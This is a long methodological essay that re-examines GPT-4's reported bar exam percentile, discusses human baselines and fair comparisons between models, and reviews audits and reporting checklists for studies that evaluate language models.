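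The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the bar exam, doesn't publish percentiles, so any percentile ranking is an estimate. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), who tested GPT-4 as OpenAI's collaborators, report a total score of 297. An early draft gave the percentile only in a footnote, based on a chart of results from one sitting of the exam. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identifies that sitting as the February 2019 exam in Illinois.

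*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared the same GPT-4 score with the scores of four groups of candidates. The table gives its approximate percentile in each group.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
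| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 has 298 points in every row. Its percentile falls by half because the people around it get stronger.

Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it at least once. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters do much worse than first-timers. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. On the charts Martínez used, the median candidate scored about 264 in February and 282 in July.

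July candidates are a better comparison, but nationally about 23% of them are also repeaters. Nobody publishes the spread of first-timers' scores, so Martínez estimated it. He assumed the scores follow a bell curve, took their average, 287.6, from official data, and worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. His tables imply that it is about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile of first-timers.

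The last row follows from the one above it. On these estimates, 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and GPT-4 beats 62% of them all. The share of successful candidates that it beats is therefore

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

The abstract of Martínez's paper gives this figure as the 48th percentile, but in his tables that percentile corresponds to a score of 300.

Which row to use depends on the claim. The July and first-timer rows are relevant to the claim that GPT-4 did better than most people who take the bar exam, and their figures agree fairly well even though Martínez reached them by different methods. The last row is better for comparing GPT-4 with qualified lawyers. The same score gets a lower percentile there because the group excludes everyone who failed. A person who passes comfortably with 280 points is only at the 15th percentile of this group.

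Martínez's estimate that GPT-4's written score is at the 15th percentile of successful candidates is probably a little too low. He got it by removing everyone with a written score below 135, as if candidates had to pass each half separately. Only the total counts, so some successful candidates scored below 135 on the written half and made up for it on the multiple-choice questions. He acknowledges that the assumption is implausible, but expects the errors on the two halves to balance out. If scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.7, for example, GPT-4's written score would be at about the 20th percentile of successful candidates, which is still a poor result on the part of the exam that most resembles a lawyer's work.

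### Doubts about the essay marks

These percentiles all assume that GPT-4 really earned 298 points, but Martínez doubts the 140 points for written work. Two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising attorney, marked the answers together by comparing them with sample answers that Maryland had published as "good". Those samples came from candidates who had passed, but Maryland doesn't disclose their marks, so it is unclear what mark an equally good answer deserves.

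Official bar exam graders work from a detailed marking guide for each question. They also practise on 30 anonymous essays until different graders give similar essays the same mark. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't reproduce this process, but said they had tried to mark conservatively. They also showed samples to other lawyers, who gave equal or higher marks. This is somewhat reassuring, though there is no sign that those lawyers had an official marking guide either.

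The conversion from marks to points adds another uncertainty. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 marks out of 6, or 70%, and its published score of 140 is also 70% of the 200 points available. On the real exam, examiners rescale the written marks to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores. An average of 4.2 could therefore be worth more or less than 140 points, depending on how well other candidates wrote.

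Martínez suspects that the true score was lower, partly because GPT-4 did worse on other exams that involve writing. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 54th percentile on the GRE writing section and between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the AP English Literature exam. These exams don't test legal analysis, so they are weak evidence about the bar exam.

If the essay score were nine points too high, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test takers on the written half, and from the 62nd to about the 52nd on the full exam.

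### The multiple-choice half

The other half of the score is much better supported. Martínez bought the same official questions and ran GPT-4 on them 50 times, five times with each combination of two prompts and five temperatures. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original study. Temperature made no significant difference, and the averages for the ten combinations ranged from 75.0% to 76.6%.

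The two original prompts also gave nearly equal results, but both told GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and specified the format of its answer. Martínez then tried a plain prompt ("Please answer the following question") and a more elaborate one with several worked examples.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Points out of 200 | Percentile among first-timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.9% | about 150 | 64th |
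| Original | 75.7% | 158 | 79th |
| With worked examples | 79.5% | about 164 | 87th |

If the written score stays at 140, the plain prompt gives a total of 290 and the elaborate prompt gives 304. Among first-time candidates, that is a difference of about 15 percentile points on the whole exam. Changing the reference group from February candidates to candidates who passed shifts GPT-4's rank by 45 percentile points.

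### The replies, and what survives

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by their 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4. They were responding to the preprint, Martínez (2023), which already included versions of all four estimates. They called their figure conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with people who took the exam before the pandemic, when students may have been better prepared.

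Neither reason addresses the main objection, that February candidates are weaker than July ones. The July chart that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. When Live Science asked OpenAI for comment for its article *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, a spokesperson pointed to an appendix of the technical report, where the relevant line names the groups that ran the exam but doesn't explain the percentile.

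GPT-4's pass on the bar exam is very likely sound. Most states that use the exam set a pass mark between 260 and 270, and the highest is 273. With its original 158 multiple-choice points, GPT-4 would fall below 270 only if its written score dropped from 140 to under 112, which is about 3.4 marks out of 6 instead of 4.2. With the 150 points it got using the plain prompt, its written score would still have to drop below 120 for the total to fall below 270. Martínez agrees that the marking would have to be wildly wrong to turn the pass into a fail. The improvement over GPT-3.5, which scored 213, doesn't depend on the choice of reference group either.

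### What a sound human baseline needs

The bar exam offers results from real candidates, but many human baselines come from small groups that researchers recruited themselves, and readers need to know who those people were. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine learning has lacked an agreed way to measure how well people do. They also point out that some studies don't report how many people were tested or how skilled they were.

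Human scores, like model scores, are uncertain when they come from a small sample. *SuperGLUE*, a 2019 benchmark, includes human scores for all ten of its language tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that these scores are unreliable and reports that some came from random samples of 100 questions. A human score of 90% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%, so a model that scores 92% hasn't clearly beaten people.

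Human scores also depend on how researchers combine people's answers. *SuperGLUE* (2019) describes collecting five workers' answers to each question and taking the majority vote. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model that scores 88% would then score below the majority vote but above the typical worker. Real workers tend to make the same mistakes, so voting usually helps less than this, but a paper should still make clear whether its "human performance" refers to a majority vote or a typical individual.

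A human baseline also depends on how hard people try. *SuperGLUE* trained its workers and paid them an average of $23.75 an hour, whereas the 2023 critique reports average pay of $3.60 an hour for one human baseline. Bar candidates have a strong incentive to pass but little incentive to score higher than that. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, reports Martínez's comparison with a military fitness test, in which someone who needs to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it faster. A high percentile on the bar exam is therefore less impressive than the same percentile on an admissions test, where every point can help.

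People and models should answer the same questions. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* handles this well. GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of 937 questions from three German medical licensing exams, and students averaged 76%. The models couldn't process images, so the researchers checked whether leaving out the questions that needed one made the exams easier. The students' scores stayed about the same, so the remaining questions were not noticeably easier. This check required knowing how students had done on each question.

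The bar exam comparison was looser. GPT-4 answered essay questions from July 2022 and a practice set of multiple-choice questions, while the Illinois candidates had sat earlier exams. Scaled scores are meant to allow for such differences, but Illinois hadn't yet adopted the Uniform Bar Exam when it published those charts. Katz and colleagues also report that GPT-4 scored above the human average in five of seven legal subjects, but those averages came from the examiners' study platform, whose users may still have been preparing for the exam.

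Papers seem most likely to omit time limits and which tools were allowed. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests that combine images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. These aren't studies of ChatGPT, but omitting the time limit would matter just as much in an exam study. Bar candidates get an average of 1 minute 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question and 30 minutes for each essay, with no books.

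Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes the bar exam open-book, because it was trained on so much text. This is only partly persuasive, since candidates also spend months memorising law. The objection is stronger against claims about GPT-4's legal reasoning than against claims about how useful its answers are.

Researchers sometimes present a task differently to models than to people. Katz and colleagues split each essay question into its parts and sent them one at a time, because the models then wrote more detailed answers. Human candidates have to divide up the question and their time themselves. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites earlier work on how such differences can hide what people or machines are able to do. They can also put the model at a disadvantage, for instance when an awkward reply format lowers its score without making the question harder for people.

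*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks for most of these facts, including the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, the standard asks for an explanation and some other point of reference. Allowing this is sensible, because a poor baseline can be more misleading than none.

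### Comparing one model with another

Comparing two models requires the same conditions for both, just as comparing a model with a person does. In Gilson and colleagues' study, the same version of ChatGPT got 64.4% on one set of medical questions and 44% on another. A rival model that scored 55% would look worse than ChatGPT on the first set and better on the second. If two studies used overlapping sets, the fairest comparison is between the models' scores on the shared questions.

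Differences in prompting effort can also distort comparisons between systems. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy on the bar exam ranged from 70.9% to 79.5% depending on the prompt, so a system scoring 75% could rank above or below GPT-4. OpenAI's main table of academic tests compares GPT-4 with rival scores taken from other groups' work. On a set of school science questions, GPT-4 was given 25 worked examples, while the best earlier language model was given eight. GPT-4 led by 11 points, but the table doesn't show how much of that lead came from the extra examples.

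The table is more reliable as a comparison with GPT-3.5, which had the same number of examples as GPT-4 on all seven tests. The two models were treated differently only on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where GPT-4 scored 92.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%. Only GPT-4 was prompted to reason step by step, and its training included some of GSM8K's practice problems. OpenAI disclosed both facts, but readers can't tell how much of the 35-point gap is due to them and how much to the difference between the models.

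A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so using the same prompt for both can make a comparison unfair. Researchers can instead try the same set of prompts on each model and report the averages, or search for a good prompt for each model, with the same number of attempts, and then test the best ones on new questions.

Scores copied from older papers often combine several of these problems. Bommarito and Katz reported a headline score of 50.3% on a practice bar exam for text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. Katz and colleagues later tested that model and an early version of ChatGPT on a newer practice exam.

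| Test | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Older exam, best prompt and settings | 50.3% | Not tested |
| Newer exam, average of all runs | 45.1% | 49.2% |

ChatGPT led the older model by about four points when both answered the same questions, but comparing the older model's 50.3% with ChatGPT's 49.2% would make the older model look slightly better. The older paper's averages across prompts and settings were between 42% and 46%, so the older model's drop from 50.3% probably came mostly from no longer selecting the best result, and less from the change of exam.

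ChatGPT's four-point lead on about 200 questions could be due to chance, and ChatGPT led in only four of the seven legal subjects. The fair comparison therefore removes the older model's apparent lead but does not establish that ChatGPT was better at law. GPT-4 scored 75.7% on the same questions, and its 26-point lead is far too large to be due to chance.

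## What published studies leave out

Readers can spot the faults described so far only when researchers report which model they tested, what they asked it and how they marked the answers. Several teams have counted how often researchers omit these facts in large numbers of papers. Their counts differ widely, mostly because the teams used different criteria for whether a paper had reported the model's version.

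### The first year of ChatGPT papers

In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) searched research databases and conference proceedings for papers that appeared between late November 2022 and early October 2023. They found 212 that ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on some task, of which 70 had passed peer review and 142 were preprints. They then checked each paper for its prompts, code, data and model version.

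Most papers included their prompts (192, or 91%), but only 113 (53%) linked to a repository (an online folder of code or data) that existed and was not empty. About 40% of the peer-reviewed papers and 23% of the preprints gave the model version. These figures are generous because Balloccu and colleagues also accepted the dates of the tests when researchers had used the ChatGPT website. The other 150 papers gave neither.

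Only 23 papers (11%) compared ChatGPT with an open model or older method on the same questions. In 101 papers, the researchers compared it with neither. In the other 88, they scored the systems on different questions, typically ChatGPT on a random sample and the other systems on the whole test.

Some studies don't need to compare ChatGPT with another program. A study of whether it can pass a nursing exam, for example, needs only a pass mark. Unequal comparisons are harder to defend. Readers could easily miss them because authors tended to give the size of the full test early in the paper but put the number of questions ChatGPT answered, often only 10 to 50, in a footnote or an appendix.

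This audit also produced the estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million test samples to OpenAI. The estimate covers the 90 papers (42%) whose authors used the chat interface. Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of these authors had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations.

The total is a rough estimate. When a paper didn't mention sampling, the team assumed that its authors had sent the whole dataset, and 93.8% of the samples come from datasets that the team counted whole. Only 5.6%, or about 264,000, come from what the authors called a test or development set. But the total leaves out questions that researchers tried and never wrote about. Exposure also doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the samples.

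### Omissions in medical papers

*Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies of health advice from chatbots, nearly all of which tested ChatGPT. The reviewers searched three databases in October 2023. Two researchers screened each record, and a third settled disagreements.

Only one of the 137 studies fully described the model version. The date of the queries was given in 54 (39%), blinding was reported in 16 (12%), and the temperature setting was given in two. Ninety-three studies (68%) included their full prompts, but only 65 (47%) included all of the chatbot's replies. In 89 studies (65%), the investigators judged the replies by their own opinion, without a reference standard.

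Some of these counts are slightly off. The studies with and without prompt testing add up to 139. Huo and colleagues also list no study that randomised the order of the replies, although Ayers and colleagues did so in their Reddit study, which is in the sample. Errors of one or two studies barely change the finding that about 12% reported blinding.

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period. Three reviewers independently read 246 radiology studies published between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2024. Every study named its model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version, 35.8% the date of access, 41.1% the full prompts, and 16.7% the temperature or a similar setting.

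Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after July 2024, when the first of two checklists for medical research on language models came out. They found no improvement, and the share of studies with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence against checklists because the later group covers only about five months, and many of its researchers had probably finished their work before they could have read one.

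Papers in leading journals reported some details more often. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) summarises an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 medical papers from November 2022 to June 2024, all from journals in the top tenth of their fields. Ko's team checked each paper against the MI-CLEAR-LLM reporting checklist and found a model version in 96.9%, the date of the queries in 50.9% and the exact prompts in 49.1%. Only 15.1% explained how the researchers had handled randomness in the replies, and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access.

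### Why the version counts run from 1% to 97%

| Audit | Papers | What counted as giving the version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | 137 health-advice studies | A full description of the version | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | 246 radiology studies | The exact version | 27.6% |
| Balloccu and colleagues | 212 papers from many fields | The version or the dates of the tests | 29% |
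| Ko and colleagues | 159 papers in leading medical journals | The version, probably including a name such as "GPT-4" | 96.9% |

Journal quality explains part of the range. The query date is a useful check because it means much the same thing in each medical audit. Ko's team, which audited leading journals, found it in 50.9% of papers, compared with 39.4% for Huo and colleagues and 35.8% for Suh and colleagues. Leading journals were therefore ahead by 11 to 15 points in reporting dates, but by 69 to 96 points in reporting model versions.

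Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what counts as giving the version. Huo and colleagues found one study that met their strict standard, but they note in a table footnote that 59 studies specified ChatGPT 3.5 or 4. The share of their studies that gave the version is therefore 1% or 43%, depending on the standard.

If the 96.9% includes names such as "GPT-4", readers of leading medical journals can nearly always tell whether a study tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which matters because the two differ by some 23 points on medical exams. The lower figures mean that readers usually can't tell which snapshot the researchers tested.

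Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, used a program to search the titles and abstracts of 11,628 medical records. Among records that named a model, 67.8% also contained a version, an access date, a setting such as temperature or something equivalent. A definition this loose can produce a high figure even from abstracts. For randomised trials the share was only 50%, and the researchers concluded that half of this evidence can't be traced to a definite version. That conclusion goes too far, because the program did not search the methods sections, where authors normally put such details.

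*Exploring Reproducibility Issues Related to the Use of Large Language Models*, a survey of about 170 clinical studies, found that 42% gave neither a version nor a date, either of which would help a reader identify the model.

### Missing dates and settings in newer papers

Gringras and Salahshoor's own audit is much larger and goes well beyond medicine. They searched OpenAlex, an index of research papers, for work published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that tested language models. They used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to read the titles and abstracts, and the 4,766 full texts they could get. They coded a sample by hand to check the model's output.

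Only 18.4% of the full texts reported when the test took place. The figure was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding, with no clear change over the years. The overall figure is lower than in the medical audits partly because Gringras and Salahshoor included journals of every rank and told the model not to accept indirect evidence, such as the paper's submission date.

Most papers on newer models don't report the settings those models introduced. Of 524 full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor emphasize a figure of 2.2%, but that comes from abstracts, which have little room for settings. Of the full texts on models that could use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied to their model. That share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

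### How far behind the best model?

Gringras and Salahshoor also asked how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale. For each paper,

capability gap = index of the best public model at the time of the test − index of the best model tested

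The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older and smaller model.

This calculation needs the date of the test, which most papers don't give. Where it was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption.

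| Date of the test | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 |

In the first three rows, Gringras and Salahshoor still used the real date whenever a paper gave one.

If the assumed test date is too late, a model looks more outdated than it was when tested. Suppose a team tested GPT-3.5 in early March 2023, days before GPT-4 came out, and published in December. The team used the best model available, so the true gap is zero. If the paper doesn't state the test date, the method places the test in June, when GPT-4 was available and 12.63 points ahead.

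The assumed test dates are probably too late. Gringras and Salahshoor chose 180 days because that is roughly the usual time between submission and publication. This leaves no time to mark the answers and write the paper, so the real tests must often have been earlier, and the median of 10.45 is likely an overestimate. Allowing a full year brings the median close to the 3.52 from papers with stated dates.

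3.52 isn't necessarily the right figure for the whole literature, because the 746 papers are a small and unusual group, and authors who date their tests may also take more care over which model they use. Many papers also identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as GPT-3.5. When they guessed the model from the paper's date instead, the 10.45 figure fell to 9.01.

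The median gap stayed above zero under every assumption, so the typical paper tested something weaker than the best model of the time. The gap also grew by about four points a year in the main analysis. The direction of both findings is much better established than their size.

### Models age before the paper reaches a journal

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 and calculated how old the newest model in each was at publication. The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026.

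Part of the early rise was unavoidable because ChatGPT was only months old in 2023. The sample also changed, because almost all the papers from 2023 and 2024 came from existing reviews, while almost all those from 2026 came from new searches. The level is better supported than the trend. Gabashvili found a median of 14.2 months for health papers alone, and cites a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers with the same median.

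By 2026, 97% of the papers that tested a model with an identifiable successor came out after that successor's release. This is a less serious problem than the percentage suggests, because developers now release models every few months and a successor may be only slightly better.

Most of the delay between a model's release and the publication of its evaluation comes before peer review. Among 545 journal articles with usable dates, the median model was 299 days old when the manuscript reached the journal, and publication took a median of another 137 days. For 398 (80.6%) of the 494 articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out at submission, so faster review would have kept only the remaining fifth ahead of the next model.

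These figures may make authors look slower than they were. A journal's date of receipt doesn't show whether other journals had already rejected the paper, so some of the time before submission was spent in peer review elsewhere. Only about a third of the journal articles had a date of receipt.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a widening lag in medicine too. The average time between the release of the newest model named in a paper and the paper's publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026. The lag would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept to their 2023 mix of model families instead of moving to newer models.

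Randomised trials, usually the most trusted kind of medical evidence, tested especially old models. Their lag was typically more than a year longer than that of other studies. About 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the extra lag to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials, because trials of families still being updated had no extra lag.

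Their method makes that result almost inevitable. When a paper names GPT-4, the program counts the time since the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, even if the researchers used an older version. A trial that used the March 2023 snapshot for two years could therefore look nearly up to date. The comparison also includes only 22 trials, so slowness remains a plausible cause.

### When one model stands for "AI"

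An old model misleads readers most when the authors draw conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts do this (95% interval 47.3 to 57.9), and that the practice is becoming more common. The DeepSeek model flagged only about 42% of abstracts. On the sample coded by hand, however, it missed about a quarter of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. The usual correction for an imperfect grader then gives

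(0.42 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.25) = 0.53

The judgement is partly subjective. The figure is 50.2% with one coder's labels as the standard and 58.6% with the other's, so "about half" is as precise as the evidence allows.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the problem with an invented case. A team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without a reasoning mode, tools or web search. The team writes in its abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper turns this into a headline about AI. A doctor who reads only the headline may give up on much stronger systems that the team didn't test.

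Researchers who test ten leading models have good grounds for general conclusions about "language models", but the audit puts their paper in the same category as one that tests a single old model.

The main reply to worries about age is that an old model's result stays true of that model. Gringras and Salahshoor accept this themselves, writing that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and Gabashvili points out that a successor's release doesn't invalidate earlier findings. They are right, and old results are also useful for measuring progress and for anyone who still uses the model. But this reply applies only if the paper identifies the model. If a paper says just "ChatGPT", readers can't tell which model the result is true of, and they often can't rerun the test because OpenAI has retired the models it could have used.

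General conclusions about AI also hold up better over time when the model succeeded than when it failed. Once one model passes an exam, later models can't change the fact that AI can pass it, but one model's failure is weak evidence about other models of its day and even weaker evidence about later ones. Outdated models would therefore do the most harm if papers with negative conclusions relied on them more heavily. Gringras and Salahshoor checked for this and found no clear difference. The models tested in papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the best model than those in papers with positive ones, a difference well within chance.

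They also counted papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the best one, either used a bare-bones test or did not disclose their settings, and drew a general conclusion without any human comparison. In the fields where they expected a human comparison, 790 of 8,921 papers (8.9%) had all three problems. Their strict cut-offs lower this figure, but most of the test dates used to calculate it are assumed, which probably raises it.

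## What the reporting standards ask for

The audits disagreed partly because they had no shared list of what a paper should report. Reporting standards are meant to provide one. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues urged researchers to publish a model's result on every test item, not just the total. At least ten checklists have followed. They call for much more detail about how researchers ran the test, but hardly any call for item-by-item results.

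### Checklists for medical studies

*A Preliminary Checklist (METRICS) to Standardize the Design and Reporting of Studies* (Sallam, Barakat and Sallam, 2024) is based on 34 health care papers with "ChatGPT", "Bing" or "Bard" in the title. Each of the three authors listed methodological features that recurred or could change a paper's conclusions. They agreed on nine themes, including the model and its settings, the dates of testing, the number of questions and whether researchers chose the questions at random.

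METRICS also rates each theme from 1 to 5, which mixes the quality of a study with the quality of its report. A study that used more than 500 questions gets the top rating for question count. A study that reports testing a single case gets the same bottom rating as one that reports no number.

Park, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, proposed a narrower list called MI-CLEAR-LLM. Its six items cover the model, the prompts, the number of attempts and whether the test questions were independent of the model's training. Park and colleagues worried that readers who don't know the number of attempts can't rule out that the researchers cherry-picked the best answers. The list is the judgement of five experts, one of whom edits the radiology journal that published it as an editorial. The journal said it would ask authors or reviewers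 to use it.

A year later, Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) published an enlarged version in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*. They added an item on how researchers accessed the model, because more researchers were using APIs or running open models themselves. They recommend the API for standalone exam questions, partly because a chatbot website may use stored information about the user.

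Other medical guidelines came from larger groups using a *Delphi process*, in which experts rate proposed items over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) extended an established guideline for studies that predict diagnoses and outcomes. They started with 64 candidate items and ended with 19 main items divided into 50 subitems, 32 of which apply to every study. The rest depend on the study's design and task. For instance, a multiple-choice exam counts as a classification task. The group shortened the Delphi process to keep up with the field, and acknowledge that this may have limited the range of opinion behind the list.

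*Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) covers studies in which a chatbot gives health advice or summarises medical evidence. The collaborative began with a systematic review, surveyed 531 people in a Delphi process and settled on 12 items in meetings of a 48-member panel. According to the EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, six journals published the guideline simultaneously.

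### Software engineering, developers' reports and other fields

Software engineers often build tools around a model, so their guidelines cover more than the model and the prompt. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) sorts studies into seven types, including testing a model on coding tasks and using one as a judge. Its eight guidelines separate what researchers must do from what they should do, which varies by type of study. The 22 authors developed the guidelines in meetings every two weeks, and each had to support every recommendation.

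Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, read 286 papers from three leading conferences, then asked members of the committees that choose the papers what they expected to see. Of 612 people invited, 105 replied, and the team analysed 89 responses. The resulting guideline has seven "must" items, three "should" items and one "may" item.

This method makes the guideline's priorities easy to justify, but it could rank only the items included in the survey. The survey's rating questions left out temperature and similar settings. Five respondents raised these settings in their comments, but the final guideline doesn't mention them.

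Two further proposals concern the reports that developers publish about their own models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Besides ordinary facts about the test, it asks developers to state in advance which results would indicate a dangerous capability, and to report how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed.

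In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) draw on a review of 68 papers about reporting problems to propose a short summary card for any general-purpose model. The card has a fixed form, which makes missing information easy to see. In their sample card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, the metric is missing for 6 of the 11 capability tests and the safety section is empty.

Gringras and Salahshoor wrote VERSIO-AI, a 13-item list for tests of off-the-shelf models in any field. They describe it as a candidate and have invited comments. TRIPOD-LLM already has a category for testing an existing model, and Sallam's and Park's teams designed their checklists for such tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor's claim that no earlier framework covers this kind of study is too strong. It is closer to true in law and education.

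### What each checklist requires

The table compares seven of these checklists. "Partly" means a checklist covers only part of the fact or covers it only in general terms. The TRIPOD-LLM column is for a test of an existing model on a multiple-choice exam. The STREAM and VERSIO-AI columns follow those standards' summary lists.

| Fact to report | METRICS | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | TRIPOD-LLM | Korn and colleagues | STREAM | EvalCards | VERSIO-AI |
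|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Test date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Access route | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Configuration | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Full prompt | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Development of the prompt | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
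| Source of the items | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Number of items | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sampling of the items | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Number of runs | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grading procedure | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Uncertainty | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Human baseline | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
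| Output for each item | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |

None of the seven standards fully requires authors to publish the model's output for each test item. TRIPOD-LLM requires them to say whether their data are available, and STREAM asks for one example question with the model's response. Baltes and colleagues come closest to the 2023 proposal in *Science* because they recommend publishing logs of the exchanges with the model.

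TRIPOD-LLM covers every row at least partly, but often in general terms. For example, it requires authors to describe how they designed and selected their prompts, but does not explicitly require the prompt text. MI-CLEAR-LLM is more specific about the model and the prompts, but an author could complete it without saying how many questions the model answered.

The requirement to report the model's version is another weak point. TRIPOD-LLM asks for the version without saying whether "GPT-4" is enough, although Gallifant and colleagues add in their discussion that authors should give the version's date. Under MI-CLEAR-LLM, authors should "ideally" give the snapshot but don't have to. Korn and colleagues insist on an exact version, but their example, "GPT-4 2024-08-06", gives the date of a GPT-4o snapshot. VERSIO-AI has the safest wording because it requires the provider's exact identifier,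 which an author can copy from the code.

VERSIO-AI is also the only one of the seven checklists that explicitly asks whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Several of the others would cover this under "settings", where an author could easily miss it.

### "We asked ChatGPT 50 questions and it got 80% right"

This sentence could summarise many early studies. A complete methods entry for an invented study might read:

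> We tested GPT-4o (snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, training cutoff October 2023) through OpenAI's own API on 3–5 March 2025, at temperature 1 and without added instructions, tools or web access. The questions came from the June 2024 national pharmacy exam, which the exam board has never published. We excluded 38 of its 450 questions because they needed a picture, then drew 50 of the other 412 at random. We sent each question in a separate request, with its four options in the original order. The appendix gives the full prompt, which we chose from three versions by testing them on 20 questions from the 2023 exam. We ran the 50 questions five times. A program read the letter after the word "Answer" but could not read three of the 250 replies, which we marked wrong after checking that none of them chose an option. Average accuracy was 80% (95% interval 71% to 89%, calculated across questions after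 averaging the runs), and single runs scored from 76% to 84%. GPT-4o got 34 questions right in every run and 46 in at least one. The 1,900 candidates, who sat the exam without books, averaged 72% on the same 50 questions. The online supplement contains every answer with its mark and the text of 40 questions, and the exam board holds the other ten.

Each added fact lets a reader check for a particular error.

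| Added fact | Error a reader can check for |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | A later paper compares the 80% with a score from another GPT-4o snapshot as if the two were the same model. |
| Test dates | Someone cites the result as a description of today's ChatGPT. |
| OpenAI's own API | A reseller supplied a different model, or the authors draw conclusions about the ChatGPT website. |
| Temperature and tools | The authors used unusual settings, or the model looked up the answers online. |
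| Unpublished exam from after the cutoff | The model remembered the answers from its training data. |
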